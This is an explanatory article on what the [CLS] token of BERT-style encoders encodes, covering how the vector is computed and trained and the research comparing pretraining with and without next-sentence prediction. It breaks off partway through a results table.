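# What the [CLS] token encodes in BERT-style encoders

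## How BERT builds and trains the [CLS] vector

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment, and other programs use those vectors to classify texts, compare them or find answers in them. BERT is an encoder, a Transformer network that takes in the whole text at once and computes each word's vector from the words on both sides of it. RoBERTa and many later encoders keep the same basic design.

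BERT places an artificial token, [CLS] (short for "classification"), at the start of every input. The token doesn't represent a word, and its final vector serves as a summary of the text. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative ones, for example, can use this vector alone. Many practitioners also take the vector from a BERT that hasn't been trained for a particular task and use it as a sentence embedding, a vector that should lie close to the vectors of texts with similar meaning. It does poorly at this, and a plain average of all the token vectors usually does better. This is partly because of how BERT computes the [CLS] vector and which training signals reach it.

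### From the input to the vector C

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The base model has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, and the large model has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. The figures below are for the base model.

The input "[CLS] the cat sat [SEP] it purred [SEP]" has two segments, each ending with the special token [SEP]. Devlin and colleagues call a segment a "sentence", but it can be any stretch of continuous text, and in pretraining it is typically much longer than one sentence. BERT's tokeniser cuts text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so a rare word may become several tokens, but this example assumes that each word stays whole. Each token's initial vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its segment (A or B) and its position.

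| Token | [CLS] | the | cat | sat | [SEP] | it | purred | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

For each input token, BERT adds a token embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding. In the copy of the model code from Google Research (2024), a normalisation step rescales this sum before the first layer. The [CLS] token always has the same token embedding, position 0 and segment A, so its starting vector is identical for every text. Anything the final [CLS] vector holds about the text must come from the other positions through self-attention, the only route between positions.

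Self-attention works as follows. Three learned matrices turn each token's current vector x into a query q = xQ, a key k = xK and a value v = xV. To update [CLS], the layer takes the dot product of the [CLS] query with the key of every token, [CLS] included. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / 8) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / 8)

The new content for [CLS] is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by 8, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each layer runs 12 such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and works with vectors of 64 numbers, which is why the scores are divided by 8, the square root of 64. The layer joins the 12 results, mixes them with another matrix and adds them to the previous [CLS] vector. A small feed-forward network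 then transforms the vector at each position separately.

After 12 layers, the vector at position 0 is the [CLS] vector. Devlin and colleagues call it C, and they call the final vector of any other token i Tᵢ. From the second layer on, [CLS] draws on vectors that already include context from other tokens, so the vector for "purred" may already carry information about the cat. A summary token at the front depends on attention in both directions. In a left-to-right model such as OpenAI's GPT, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so a token placed first would receive no information from the text.

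### The two pretraining tasks

Pretraining sets all these weights. Devlin and colleagues trained the model on two tasks at the same time, using 3.3 billion words of unlabeled English text from books and Wikipedia.

In masked language modelling (MLM), the model predicts hidden tokens from their context. A script picks 15% of the tokens in each input, replaces 80% of those with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. In the eight-token example, 15% rounds to a single token, say "cat". The model uses T₂, the final vector at that position, to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to "cat". For the loss to be low, T₂ must contain information from "sat" and "purred".

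In Google AI Language's *create_pretraining_data.py* (2018), the loop that collects candidates for masking skips [CLS] and [SEP]. *The Dataset for Pretraining BERT*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, follows the same rule. The [CLS] position therefore has no word of its own to predict. Its final vector, C, also has no effect on predictions at other positions, because the vectors of the last layer do not feed into one another. T₂, for example, depends on the vectors of layer 11 and not on C, so replacing C with random numbers would not change the MLM loss.

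MLM shapes C indirectly because it trains the weight matrices that the [CLS] position shares with every other position. Other tokens can also attend to [CLS] in the lower layers, so its intermediate vectors receive a signal from word prediction, but its final vector does not.

Next-sentence prediction (NSP) trains C directly. The model uses C to predict whether the second segment followed the first in the source text. In half of the training inputs it did, as "it purred" might follow "the cat sat". In the other half, the script inserts a random second segment, and the correct answer is "not next". Devlin and colleagues report that the trained model reaches 97–98% accuracy on this task.

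That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a change of topic will often reveal a false segment. Google's script draws the random segment from a randomly chosen document and tries up to ten times to avoid the document it is working on, so false segments nearly always come from a different text, usually on a different subject. (Slightly more than half of the segments are false, since the script always inserts a random segment when it has only one sentence to work with.) High accuracy on this task requires C to encode whether two passages belong together, but not much about what either of them says.

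The pretraining loss is the average MLM loss plus the average NSP loss. For each input, BERT makes one yes-or-no prediction from C and, if the input has 128 tokens, about 19 word predictions from the other positions. Over a million training steps with 256 inputs each, this amounts to 256 million predictions from C. Only NSP trains C directly, so encoders that drop it, such as RoBERTa, pretrain without any direct signal at the first position.

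### The pooler output, the classifier and the mean

The part of the model that makes the NSP decision does not work on C itself. It first passes C through one more layer, which the original code names the "pooler":

p = tanh(CPᵀ + b)

probabilities of "next" and "not next" = softmax(pNᵀ)

Here P is a learned 768 by 768 matrix, b is a learned vector, and N is a learned matrix with two rows, one per answer. The tanh function maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. *NSP-BERT* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula and notes in a footnote that the BERT paper does not mention the extra layer. The layer's name is misleading, since the layer uses only the first vector and combines nothing across positions.

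The result p is the pooler output. It is easy to confuse with the [CLS] vector C because both have 768 numbers and come from position 0. Software libraries distinguish the two. Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation page lists the pooler output separately from the final vectors of all tokens, the first of which is C. AllenNLP's *ClsPooler* returns the raw first vector, with a note to use a separate pooler module for BERT. A TensorFlow tutorial compares sentences by the similarity of their pooled outputs, but its results may not hold for C, because MLM and NSP both trained the weights that produce C, while only NSP trained P and b. The tanh also compresses differences between large numbers.

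For fine-tuning on a labelled task, Devlin and colleagues add a single new matrix W with one row per label, and compute the label probabilities as

softmax(CWᵀ)

With two labels, W contains 1,536 numbers. Training adjusts W together with all 110 million existing parameters. Many fine-tuned models use p in place of C. For instance, the classification model in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert* applies its linear layer to the pooler output. The difference probably matters little after fine-tuning, because P and b change along with everything else, but it can matter a good deal in a frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed after pretraining.

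Mean pooling is the main alternative to both. It averages the vectors h₁ to hₙ of one layer:

m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The averaging formula has no parameters to learn, but it leaves open choices such as which layer to use and whether to count [CLS] and [SEP] among the n tokens. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, bert-as-service averages the second-to-last layer by default. Most of the vectors in a last-layer mean come from positions where MLM applies directly, since the script can pick any ordinary token for prediction.

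### The BERT paper's two statements about C

Devlin and colleagues describe C in two ways that seem to conflict. In the main text, they call it the "aggregate sequence representation for classification tasks". In a footnote to the passage on NSP, they write that C is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", because it was trained with NSP.

The two statements describe C at different stages. The main text is about fine-tuning BERT to classify texts, when the classifier uses C and training adjusts the whole network to make the vector fit for that use. The footnote is about C before fine-tuning. According to a code comment in OpenI's *extract features*, a copy of Google's own script, using the first vector as a "sentence vector" makes sense only because fine-tuning changes the entire model. The use of C also varies with the task. For SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test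 in which some questions have no answer in the given passage, Devlin and colleagues let the [CLS] position stand for "no answer". They score that option with C, which pretraining did not specifically prepare for this role, and compare the result with the score of the best answer span.

Devlin and colleagues did not test the footnote's claim. Their only experiment with a frozen encoder concerned individual words. They trained a small network to find the names of people, places and organisations from the base model's token vectors, without changing BERT's weights. Using the joined vectors from the last four layers, the network reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.1, against 96.4 for full fine-tuning. The last layer alone gave 94.9. Frozen token vectors therefore contain a lot of usable information, but the experiment did not measure how much a frozen C contains.

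The pretrained C carries some information about how the content of two segments fits together, so "not meaningful" is too strong if taken literally. Sun and colleagues used the pretrained NSP decision, which is computed from C alone, as a classifier without further training. They supplied a news item as the first segment and a sentence such as "This is sports news." as the second, repeated this for each possible topic, and chose the topic with the highest probability of "next". On AG News, a set of news items with four topics, the large BERT model got 77.5% right, where always naming one topic would give 25%. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, it got 75.6% right, against a baseline of 50.9%.

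In the same work, the method scored 53.9% at separating subjective from objective sentences, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When Sun and colleagues used it to judge how two related sentences were connected, such as whether one follows logically from the other, the probability of "next" was close to 1 for most pairs. They had to rank the pairs against one another to get usable answers. This is to be expected, since the vector was directly trained only to tell matching passages from random ones. These results also come from C computed for a pair of segments, as in NSP training, whereas a sentence embedding is usually computed from a single text.

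Users of the model have run into the same ambiguity. Until version 3.1.0 of the library, Hugging Face's documentation warned that the pooler output is usually not a good summary of a text's meaning and that averaging the token vectors is often better. In the forum thread *BertModel.forward() output caveat removed?*, one respondent explained that the library's classification model uses the pooler output and that experiments had given much the same results as averaging. No one seemed to remember why the warning had been there, according to the thread. The respondent gave no figures and didn't say whether the encoder in those experiments was fine-tuned or frozen, so it is unclear whether the results contradict the footnote.

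### Three meanings of "encodes"

Researchers disagree about [CLS] partly because they use "encodes" for at least three different findings, each of which requires its own kind of test.

In one sense, a vector encodes a property if a classifier can predict the property from it. The usual test is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the encoder, computes the vector h for each labelled text, trains a simple classifier softmax(hAᵀ + c) on those vectors, and measures its accuracy on texts it has not seen. The formula is almost the same as the fine-tuning head's, but here training changes only A and c. If a probe on frozen [CLS] vectors can tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones, the [CLS] vector encodes tense in this sense.

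The word can also mean that distances between vectors reflect the property. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In this sense, the [CLS] vector C encodes meaning if the vectors for "the cat sat" and "a cat was sitting" are more similar to each other than either is to the vector for "bond prices fell". This test involves no training, and all 768 numbers in C affect the score, whether or not they relate to meaning, while a probe can learn to ignore the ones that do not help.

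A linear probe can separate two groups of sentences even when their vectors have a cosine similarity close to 1. If every past-tense sentence had the vector (10, 1) and every present-tense sentence had (10, −1), a probe could tell them apart without error from the sign of the second number. But the cosine similarity between a past-tense and a present-tense sentence would be 99/101, or about 0.98. The poor similarity scores of pretrained [CLS] vectors therefore don't prove that the information is missing.

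The strictest meaning of "encodes" is that the model uses the information. In the two-number example, a model whose output layer multiplies the second number by zero does not use tense, no matter how well a probe can find it. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the tense information from C, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the model's NSP decision or predicted label changes.

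## Where the pretrained [CLS] vector gets its content

An appendix to *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the most direct evidence on which positions supply the content of C, the [CLS] vector after the last layer. In pretrained BERT, C depends most on the tokens on either side of the first [SEP], where the two segments meet. Many researchers have used attention weights for the same purpose, but these are harder to interpret.

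### Tracing [CLS] back to the input tokens

Brunner and colleagues call their method Hidden Token Attribution. It measures how sensitive a hidden vector is to each input token. Take C and the input vector of "cat", each of which has 768 numbers. For every pairing of a number in C with a number in the "cat" vector, the method computes a derivative, the rate at which the first changes as the second changes. This gives a table of 768 by 768 derivatives. The norm of the table, a single number for its overall size, is large if a slight change to "cat" moves C a lot. The method repeats this for every input token and divides each norm by the sum of all the norms:

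cᵢ = ‖∂C/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂C/∂xₖ‖

The contributions add up to 1. If an input had three tokens with norms of 6, 3 and 1, their contributions would be 60%, 30% and 10%. The same calculation works for any position and any layer. It needs no labelled task because it stops at the hidden vector rather than continuing to a prediction.

Brunner and colleagues applied it to the base model without fine-tuning. Their inputs were 408 sentence pairs from MRPC, a paraphrase recognition test, with an average length of 58 tokens per pair. For most tokens, nearby tokens contributed more than distant ones, even in the last layer. A token's own input was usually the largest single contributor to its vector, although its median share fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 10.7% after the last.

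[CLS] does not follow this pattern, since most of its context came from around position 30, roughly the middle of the input, rather than from the words next to it. When Brunner and colleagues aligned the inputs at the first [SEP], the two largest contributors were the tokens just before and just after it. The second sentence also seemed to contribute more than the first. [CLS] also took in context slowly. After the first layer, its own starting vector still had a median contribution of over 40%, more than for any other type of token, and this did not drop sharply until layer 4.

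Brunner and colleagues attribute the peak at the junction to next-sentence prediction (NSP). One way to solve this task is to check whether the end of the first segment leads into the beginning of the second. But in the one pair for which they plot all contributions to [CLS], every token contributes something, so the model may also compare the segments' overall topics. The second sentence's larger contribution is harder to explain, because a mismatch involves both segments equally. Brunner and colleagues give no reason for it.

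The NSP explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A test would need to check whether the peak disappears in an encoder that was never trained on NSP. The method is also limited because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing or replacing a word. For example, the gradient of tanh(10x) is close to zero at x = 1, yet moving x to −1 changes the output from about 1 to about −1. Attention weights can saturate in a similar way, and a token that matters a great deal may then get a low score.

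The norm also weights all changes to C equally, whether or not they affect the numbers the NSP decision depends on. A large contribution doesn't prove that the model uses the token to make that decision, or show what kind of information reaches C. In one of the pairs that Brunner and colleagues print, the tokens beside the first [SEP] are a full stop and an opening quotation mark, which have little meaning. C may be sensitive to how the two sentences connect, or only to where the boundary lies, since each input vector also includes a position and a segment embedding.

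### Attention to [CLS] and from [CLS]

Attention weights seem to offer a simpler way to find out what [CLS] draws on. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues collected the weights of all 144 heads in the base model for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each made up of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. Heads in the early layers put a lot of weight on [CLS], heads in the middle layers on [SEP], and heads in the deep layers on full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the two [SEP] tokens, compared with about 1/64 if it had been spread evenly.

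These figures are averages over all positions, so they mostly describe how much other tokens attend to [CLS]. C depends on attention in the opposite direction, from [CLS] to the other tokens. Clark and colleagues report the entropy of these attention weights, which is higher the more evenly a head spreads them. In most layers, the entropy for [CLS] was close to the average for all tokens. In the last layer it was high, at 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. They connect this with NSP, which requires the last layer to gather a summary of the whole input. Such broad attention is compatible with the peak Brunner and colleagues found at the junction. By the last layer, every position holds a mixture of many input tokens, and an even average of these mixtures can still depend more on some inputs than on others.

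In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied models fine-tuned on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. On all seven, earlier layers attended to [CLS] and later layers to [SEP]. In the last layer, [CLS] attended most to [SEP] on four tasks and to punctuation on the other three. They concluded that this pattern comes from pretraining rather than the tasks, because attention to nouns, verbs or negation words was negligible by comparison.

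Much attention goes to [SEP], which stands for no word, and Clark and colleagues suggest that this attention does nothing. They call it a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction with no effect. The weights of a head must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and [SEP] is present in every input. In one layer-8 head, for example, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also calculated how strongly the masked language modelling (MLM) loss responds to a change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, changing the weights on [SEP] hardly affects the loss.

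However, this check is of little help for [CLS]. The MLM loss does not depend on C, so what [CLS] attends to in the last layer cannot affect it. In lower layers, what [CLS] attends to affects the loss only to the extent that other tokens later use information from [CLS]. The gradient of the NSP loss would have been a better test.

Kovaleva and colleagues describe attention to the special tokens as important for reasoning across sentences, so they do not go as far as Clark and colleagues. But they also found that many attention patterns are dispensable, at least after fine-tuning. They switched off individual heads by giving every token the same weight, and on every task this improved the score for some heads, by up to 1.2 percentage points.

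### Large weights on short vectors

Even a large attention weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore measures weights and vectors together. In each head, the value matrix and then the head's part of the output matrix transform token j's vector xⱼ into f(xⱼ). Token j adds αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) to the update of token i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The length of this product, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, measures the contribution better than the weight alone. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8.

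Using 992 passages from Clark and colleagues' data, they confirmed that [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation receive large attention weights, but found that these tokens generally contribute little because their transformed vectors tend to be short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for full stops and commas, against −0.06 for all other tokens. The model also seems to shorten the vectors of common words in general, since transformed vectors tended to be longer for words that were rarer in BERT's training data (a rank correlation of 0.75).

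These results support the no-op interpretation, and they apply to [CLS] more directly than the MLM check does. Within a given head, f(x) for [SEP] is the same whichever token attends to it, so when [CLS] puts most of its weight on [SEP], it also receives a short vector.

Brunner and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by another route. The value vectors in a head have 64 numbers each, so in an input of more than 64 tokens, some value vectors must be combinations of others. Part of the attention weights then has no effect on the head's output. After they subtracted this part, the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared. For inputs shorter than 64 tokens, which include most single sentences, they found no difference between the corrected and the original weights.

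A short vector can still carry information, so the words at the junction might affect C through [SEP], if [SEP] takes in content from its neighbours and [CLS] then draws on [SEP]. Clark and colleagues doubt that [SEP] collects information this way, because it directs more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. But if [SEP] vectors are short, the remaining attention may contribute more than its share suggests. In an example from Brunner and colleagues, a [SEP] vector draws mostly on [CLS] and on the tokens around it. Neither group altered the [SEP] vectors to see whether C would change, so this route remains possible.

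### Attention sinks and a brain-recording study

Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for tokens like these, which attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning. The term comes from work on left-to-right language models, where the sink is usually the first token. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list [CLS] and [SEP] as the sinks of BERT and RoBERTa, relying mainly on research from 2019 to 2021. They describe sinks as uninformative but also call these two tokens "global semantic aggregators". Both descriptions could be true of [CLS], since a token may supply little information to other positions and still collect a lot from them. But the evidence in the survey concerns the attention that [CLS] receives, not the information it collects.

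In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) examined BERT, its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa, and several left-to-right models. In the two encoders, attention gathers on the first token in early layers and shifts to the last token in deeper ones, which agrees with the findings from 2019. Ruscio et al. interpret these attention sinks differently, however. They argue that sinks serve as fixed reference points that keep the model's vectors in a consistent relation to one another, as well as taking up unused attention weight.

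*JTCSE* (2025), which proposes a training method for sentence embeddings, argues that attention sinks harm embeddings taken from [CLS] because deeper layers focus on [SEP] or the final punctuation mark instead of [CLS]. The argument is weak as it stands, because attention to [CLS] determines what information other tokens get from it, while the final [CLS] vector depends on what information [CLS] gets from them.

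Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, measured attention from [CLS] layer by layer. They fine-tuned BERT to predict brain activity in nine people who had read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, one word at a time, in an fMRI scanner. For each brain image, the model received the 20 preceding words, regardless of sentence boundaries, and a linear layer predicted the activity from the raw [CLS] vector, which worked better than the pooler output. For comparison, they also trained only the linear layer and left BERT frozen.

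In the fine-tuned model, [CLS] attended noticeably less to [SEP] in layers 8 and 9, which are in the range where Clark and colleagues had found more than half of all attention on [SEP]. If that attention is a no-op, heads that had done nothing at the [CLS] position may have become active once C had to predict something about the text's content. Schwartz and colleagues caution that fine-tuning on any task might have the same effect. They also compared only the attention weights. [SEP] vectors tend to be short, so losing some of their contribution may matter less than what [CLS] gains from the tokens that received the weight instead.

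### Input with only one sentence

A single-sentence input, such as "[CLS] the cat sat [SEP]", has only one [SEP], at the end. It lacks the junction between segments that contributed most to [CLS] in sentence pairs. It also lacks the second segment that NSP requires, so NSP never trained the [CLS] vector on input of this form.

BERT still computes a C for such a sentence, and C differs from one sentence to the next because [CLS] attends to the words as before. But pretraining didn't require those differences to reflect what the sentence means. More of the attention may also go to [SEP] and have little effect. Kovaleva and colleagues found higher weights on [SEP] for SST-2, the film-review task, than for their other tasks. They attribute this to its single-sentence inputs, which have one [SEP] instead of two.

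It is not known which words contribute most to C when the input is a single sentence. Brunner and colleagues repeated several of their experiments on CoLA, a set of single sentences averaging 11 tokens, and got much the same results for tokens in general, but they did not repeat the measurement for [CLS].

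## Pretraining with and without next-sentence prediction

Next-sentence prediction (NSP) is the only task that trains C directly. Several groups have tested what it contributes by pretraining a second encoder without it. In BERT's own tests, the encoder without NSP did worse, but in most later tests it did as well or better. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the input format, which usually changes when NSP is removed.

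### Opposite results from BERT and RoBERTa

Devlin and colleagues pretrained a second base model on masked language modelling (MLM) alone, fine-tuned both models and compared them on five tasks. The largest difference was on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. Without NSP, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9%. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.9% on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The F1 score on SQuAD 1.1, a question-answering test, fell from 88.5 to 87.9. Accuracy hardly changed on the other two tasks, going from 86.7% to 86.5% on paraphrase recognition (MRPC) and from 92.7% to 92.6% on film reviews (SST-2).

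Devlin and colleagues concluded that next-sentence prediction (NSP) is very beneficial for question answering and inference. Only the QNLI result is large enough to support so strong a claim. They give one score per task and don't report how much scores vary between runs, so the half-point differences could be chance.

A year later, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated BERT's pretraining with four input formats. The first was BERT's own, a pair of segments with the NSP loss. The second kept the NSP loss but made each segment a single sentence. The other two dropped the NSP loss and filled the input with up to 512 tokens of continuous text, which could run into the next document in one format but stopped at the end of the document in the other. All four models were the size of BERT-base and were trained on the same kind of books and Wikipedia text. The scores below are medians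 over five random seeds. RACE is a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China.

| Input format | NSP loss | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of segments | yes | 90.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
| Pairs of single sentences | yes | 88.7 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
| Continuous text, several documents | no | 90.4 | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
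| Continuous text, one document | no | 90.6 | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |

The model pretrained without NSP on continuous text from one document scored higher than the one pretrained with BERT's format on every task except SST-2, where it scored 0.2 points lower. Most of the differences are small, so the safest reading is Liu and colleagues' conclusion that removing NSP gives equal or slightly better results.

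Pretraining on pairs of single sentences gave the lowest scores on every task. Liu and colleagues suggest that such short inputs keep the model from learning how distant parts of a text relate. Scores were lowest even on SST-2, where each input is a single sentence and training C on short texts might have helped.

The RoBERTa comparison leaves out QNLI, the task on which BERT had lost most. Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested it in *SpanBERT*, using models the size of BERT-large. They compared a model pretrained on segment pairs with NSP to one pretrained on single continuous texts without it, and both scored 93.0% on QNLI. Without NSP, the GLUE average rose from 81.1 to 81.7, and the score on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, rose from 58.6 to 63.5. Accuracy fell clearly on one task, RTE, from 74.7% to 72.1%. RTE is an inference task with only about 2,500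 training examples.

Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on TACRED, where a classifier on the [CLS] vector predicts the relation between two marked phrases in a sentence. The F1 score rose from 67.5 to 70.1 without NSP, so after fine-tuning, the [CLS] vector worked better for this task when pretraining had not trained it directly. However, five of *SpanBERT*'s six authors also worked on RoBERTa, so the two sets of results are not independent.

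### Separating the loss from the split input

These comparisons change both the loss and the input. Without NSP, segment pairs are unnecessary, so Liu and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues replaced them with continuous text. Pairs have drawbacks whatever the loss. In half of the inputs, the second segment comes from a different document, so its words are of little use for predicting hidden words in the first. Pairs also halve the length of each stretch of continuous text the model sees.

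Liu and colleagues suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have got a different result because they removed only the NSP loss from their model without NSP and kept the paired input. Joshi and colleagues state this as a fact but give no source. The explanation is plausible, but the BERT paper does not confirm it. The paper says that both models used "exactly the same pretraining data", which would fit, since Google's script prepares the pairs and the masks together before training starts. But the phrase could also just mean the same collection of texts.

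Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020), in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, separated the two factors by adding a third model. All three had the size of BERT-base and trained on 10 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, with inputs of at most 128 tokens. The first learned from MLM alone, on continuous text. The second learned from MLM and NSP, on pairs. The third, which they call "split", received the same kind of pairs as the second but had no NSP loss, so nothing in its training told it which pairs belonged together. The difference between the first two models is then the sum of two parts:

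NSP − MLM = (split − MLM) + (NSP − split)

The first bracket is the effect of splitting the input, and the second is the effect of the NSP loss once the input is split.

Splitting the input clearly lowered the average GLUE score, with most of the drop on the three inference tasks (MNLI, QNLI and RTE). Adding the NSP loss to the split model helped on these tasks, especially early in training, but the benefit then stopped growing. On the other five tasks, the NSP loss did not help and may have done some harm. The model trained on continuous text kept improving until the end of training, while both models trained on pairs levelled off.

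Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz then pretrained the first two models five times each. The mean GLUE score was 78.13 for MLM alone and 77.48 with NSP, with standard deviations of about 0.2, and the worst MLM run scored higher than the best NSP run. NSP therefore does a small but reliable amount of harm overall, at least in this set-up. How that harm divides between the two brackets is less certain, because they trained the split model only once and show its scores only as curves.

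This experiment can reconcile the earlier results. If Devlin and colleagues kept the paired input, they measured only the effect of the NSP loss on a model that already gets pairs. NSP should then help on inference tasks and do little elsewhere, which is roughly what they found. Removing it lowered scores on QNLI and MNLI but barely changed those on MRPC and SST-2. Liu and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues measured the combined effect of splitting the input into pairs and adding the NSP loss, in which the harm from splitting outweighs the benefit of the loss.

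The explanation accounts for the direction of the results better than for their size. The three models trained on about a fourteenth as many tokens as the original BERT, and the split model has no published scores to compare with BERT's 3.5-point drop on QNLI. The short inputs are less of a problem. Splitting 128 tokens leaves segments of only about 60, and splitting might do less harm with longer inputs, but BERT also spent 90% of its training steps on 128-token inputs.

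### Why NSP teaches so little

A change of topic usually shows that the second segment doesn't follow the first. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue in *ALBERT* that the model learns to detect this change because doing so is easier than judging whether one passage leads into the next. MLM already teaches much of what the model needs to detect topic changes, since the topic of a text helps to predict its hidden words. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz add that shared vocabulary often reveals the answer. For example, if the first segment mentions a cat, a vet and a vaccination, and the second mentions the vet again, "next" is a good guess regardless of what either segment says about them.

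The NSP label also carries very little information. A label with two equally likely values is worth

−(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit

In a 128-token input, BERT predicts about 19 hidden tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000, each provides at most log₂ 30,000, or about 14.9 bits, for a total of roughly 283 bits per input. The NSP label is binary and provides at most 1 bit, so by this measure it supplies less than 0.4% of the maximum training signal.

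The 283 bits are an upper limit, because many words are easy to guess. Devlin and colleagues report a perplexity of 3.99 for their base model on held-out text, so on average it was about as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. That is 2 bits per hidden token, or about 38 bits for 19 of them. Little uncertainty remains in NSP by then either, since a model that is right 97.5% of the time, and whose probabilities match its accuracy, has at most about 0.17 bits left to learn from each label.

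Although NSP provides few bits, one NSP label has about as much weight in the total loss as all 19 word predictions together, because the MLM loss is an average. The calculation also does not measure how useful each bit is. A harder yes-or-no question might improve C more with the same single bit, because answering it can require a detailed understanding of the text if no shortcut works.

### Predicting the order of two segments

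Lan and colleagues tried sentence-order prediction, in which the two segments are always consecutive and from the same document, but are reversed in half of the inputs. The model has to decide whether they are in the right order. Topic and shared vocabulary are the same in both cases, so the model can no longer use them to tell the cases apart.

"ALBERT: A Lite BERT for Self-supervised Learning of Language Representations" compares three versions of ALBERT-base, a small relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. One was trained with only MLM, one with MLM and NSP, and one with MLM and sentence-order prediction. The paper tests each version on both sentence tasks, including those it was not trained on, and also fine-tunes it on other tasks. The average in the table also includes SQuAD 1.1.

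| Extra loss | Accuracy on NSP | Accuracy on order | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 81.5 | 89.9 | 61.7 | 79.0 |
| NSP | 90.5 | 52.0 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 91.1 | 62.3 | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 64.0 | 80.1 |

The model trained on NSP was no better than chance at telling whether two segments were in the right order. The model trained on order did fairly well on NSP, although it had never seen segments from different documents paired during training. Lan and colleagues conclude that NSP teaches a model to detect only changes of topic.

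These accuracies are good evidence about the NSP decision, but weaker evidence about everything C contains. The model pretrained without a sentence loss scored only 52.4% on NSP, even though its token vectors must reflect the topic to some degree for it to predict hidden words well. The accuracies therefore seem to depend on whether the model was pretrained to produce the answer. A new classifier trained on the NSP model's frozen [CLS] vectors might still find some trace of sentence order.

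After fine-tuning, the model trained on order was about one point better on average than the other two. It gained most on SQuAD 2.0 and RACE, which involve passages of several sentences, and did worse than the NSP model on SST-2. This time the NSP model did better than the model with no extra loss, but by only 0.2 points.

*Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020) proposes a harder version of next-sentence prediction called CONPONO. The model must also predict the order of passages several sentences apart. The false candidates include random passages and others from the same paragraph, which are harder to rule out by topic alone.

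### Other losses on the [CLS] vector

NSP's poor results could mean that training [CLS] directly is a bad idea, or only that NSP is a bad way to do it. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz tested seven tasks that use the [CLS] vector, each combined with MLM. The table gives the GLUE average and the scores on two GLUE tasks, RTE (inference) and CoLA (grammatical acceptability). Each row comes from a single pretraining run.

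| Task added to MLM | What the model predicts | GLUE average | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.8 | 60.6 | 51.5 |
| NSP | Next segment, or one from another document | 77.5 | 58.1 | 48.3 |
| Sentence corruption | Whether someone has altered the words | 78.0 | 59.2 | 46.6 |
| Sentence distance | Next, elsewhere in the document, or another document | 78.7 | 62.5 | 47.7 |
| Adjacent sentence | Next, previous, or another document | 79.0 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
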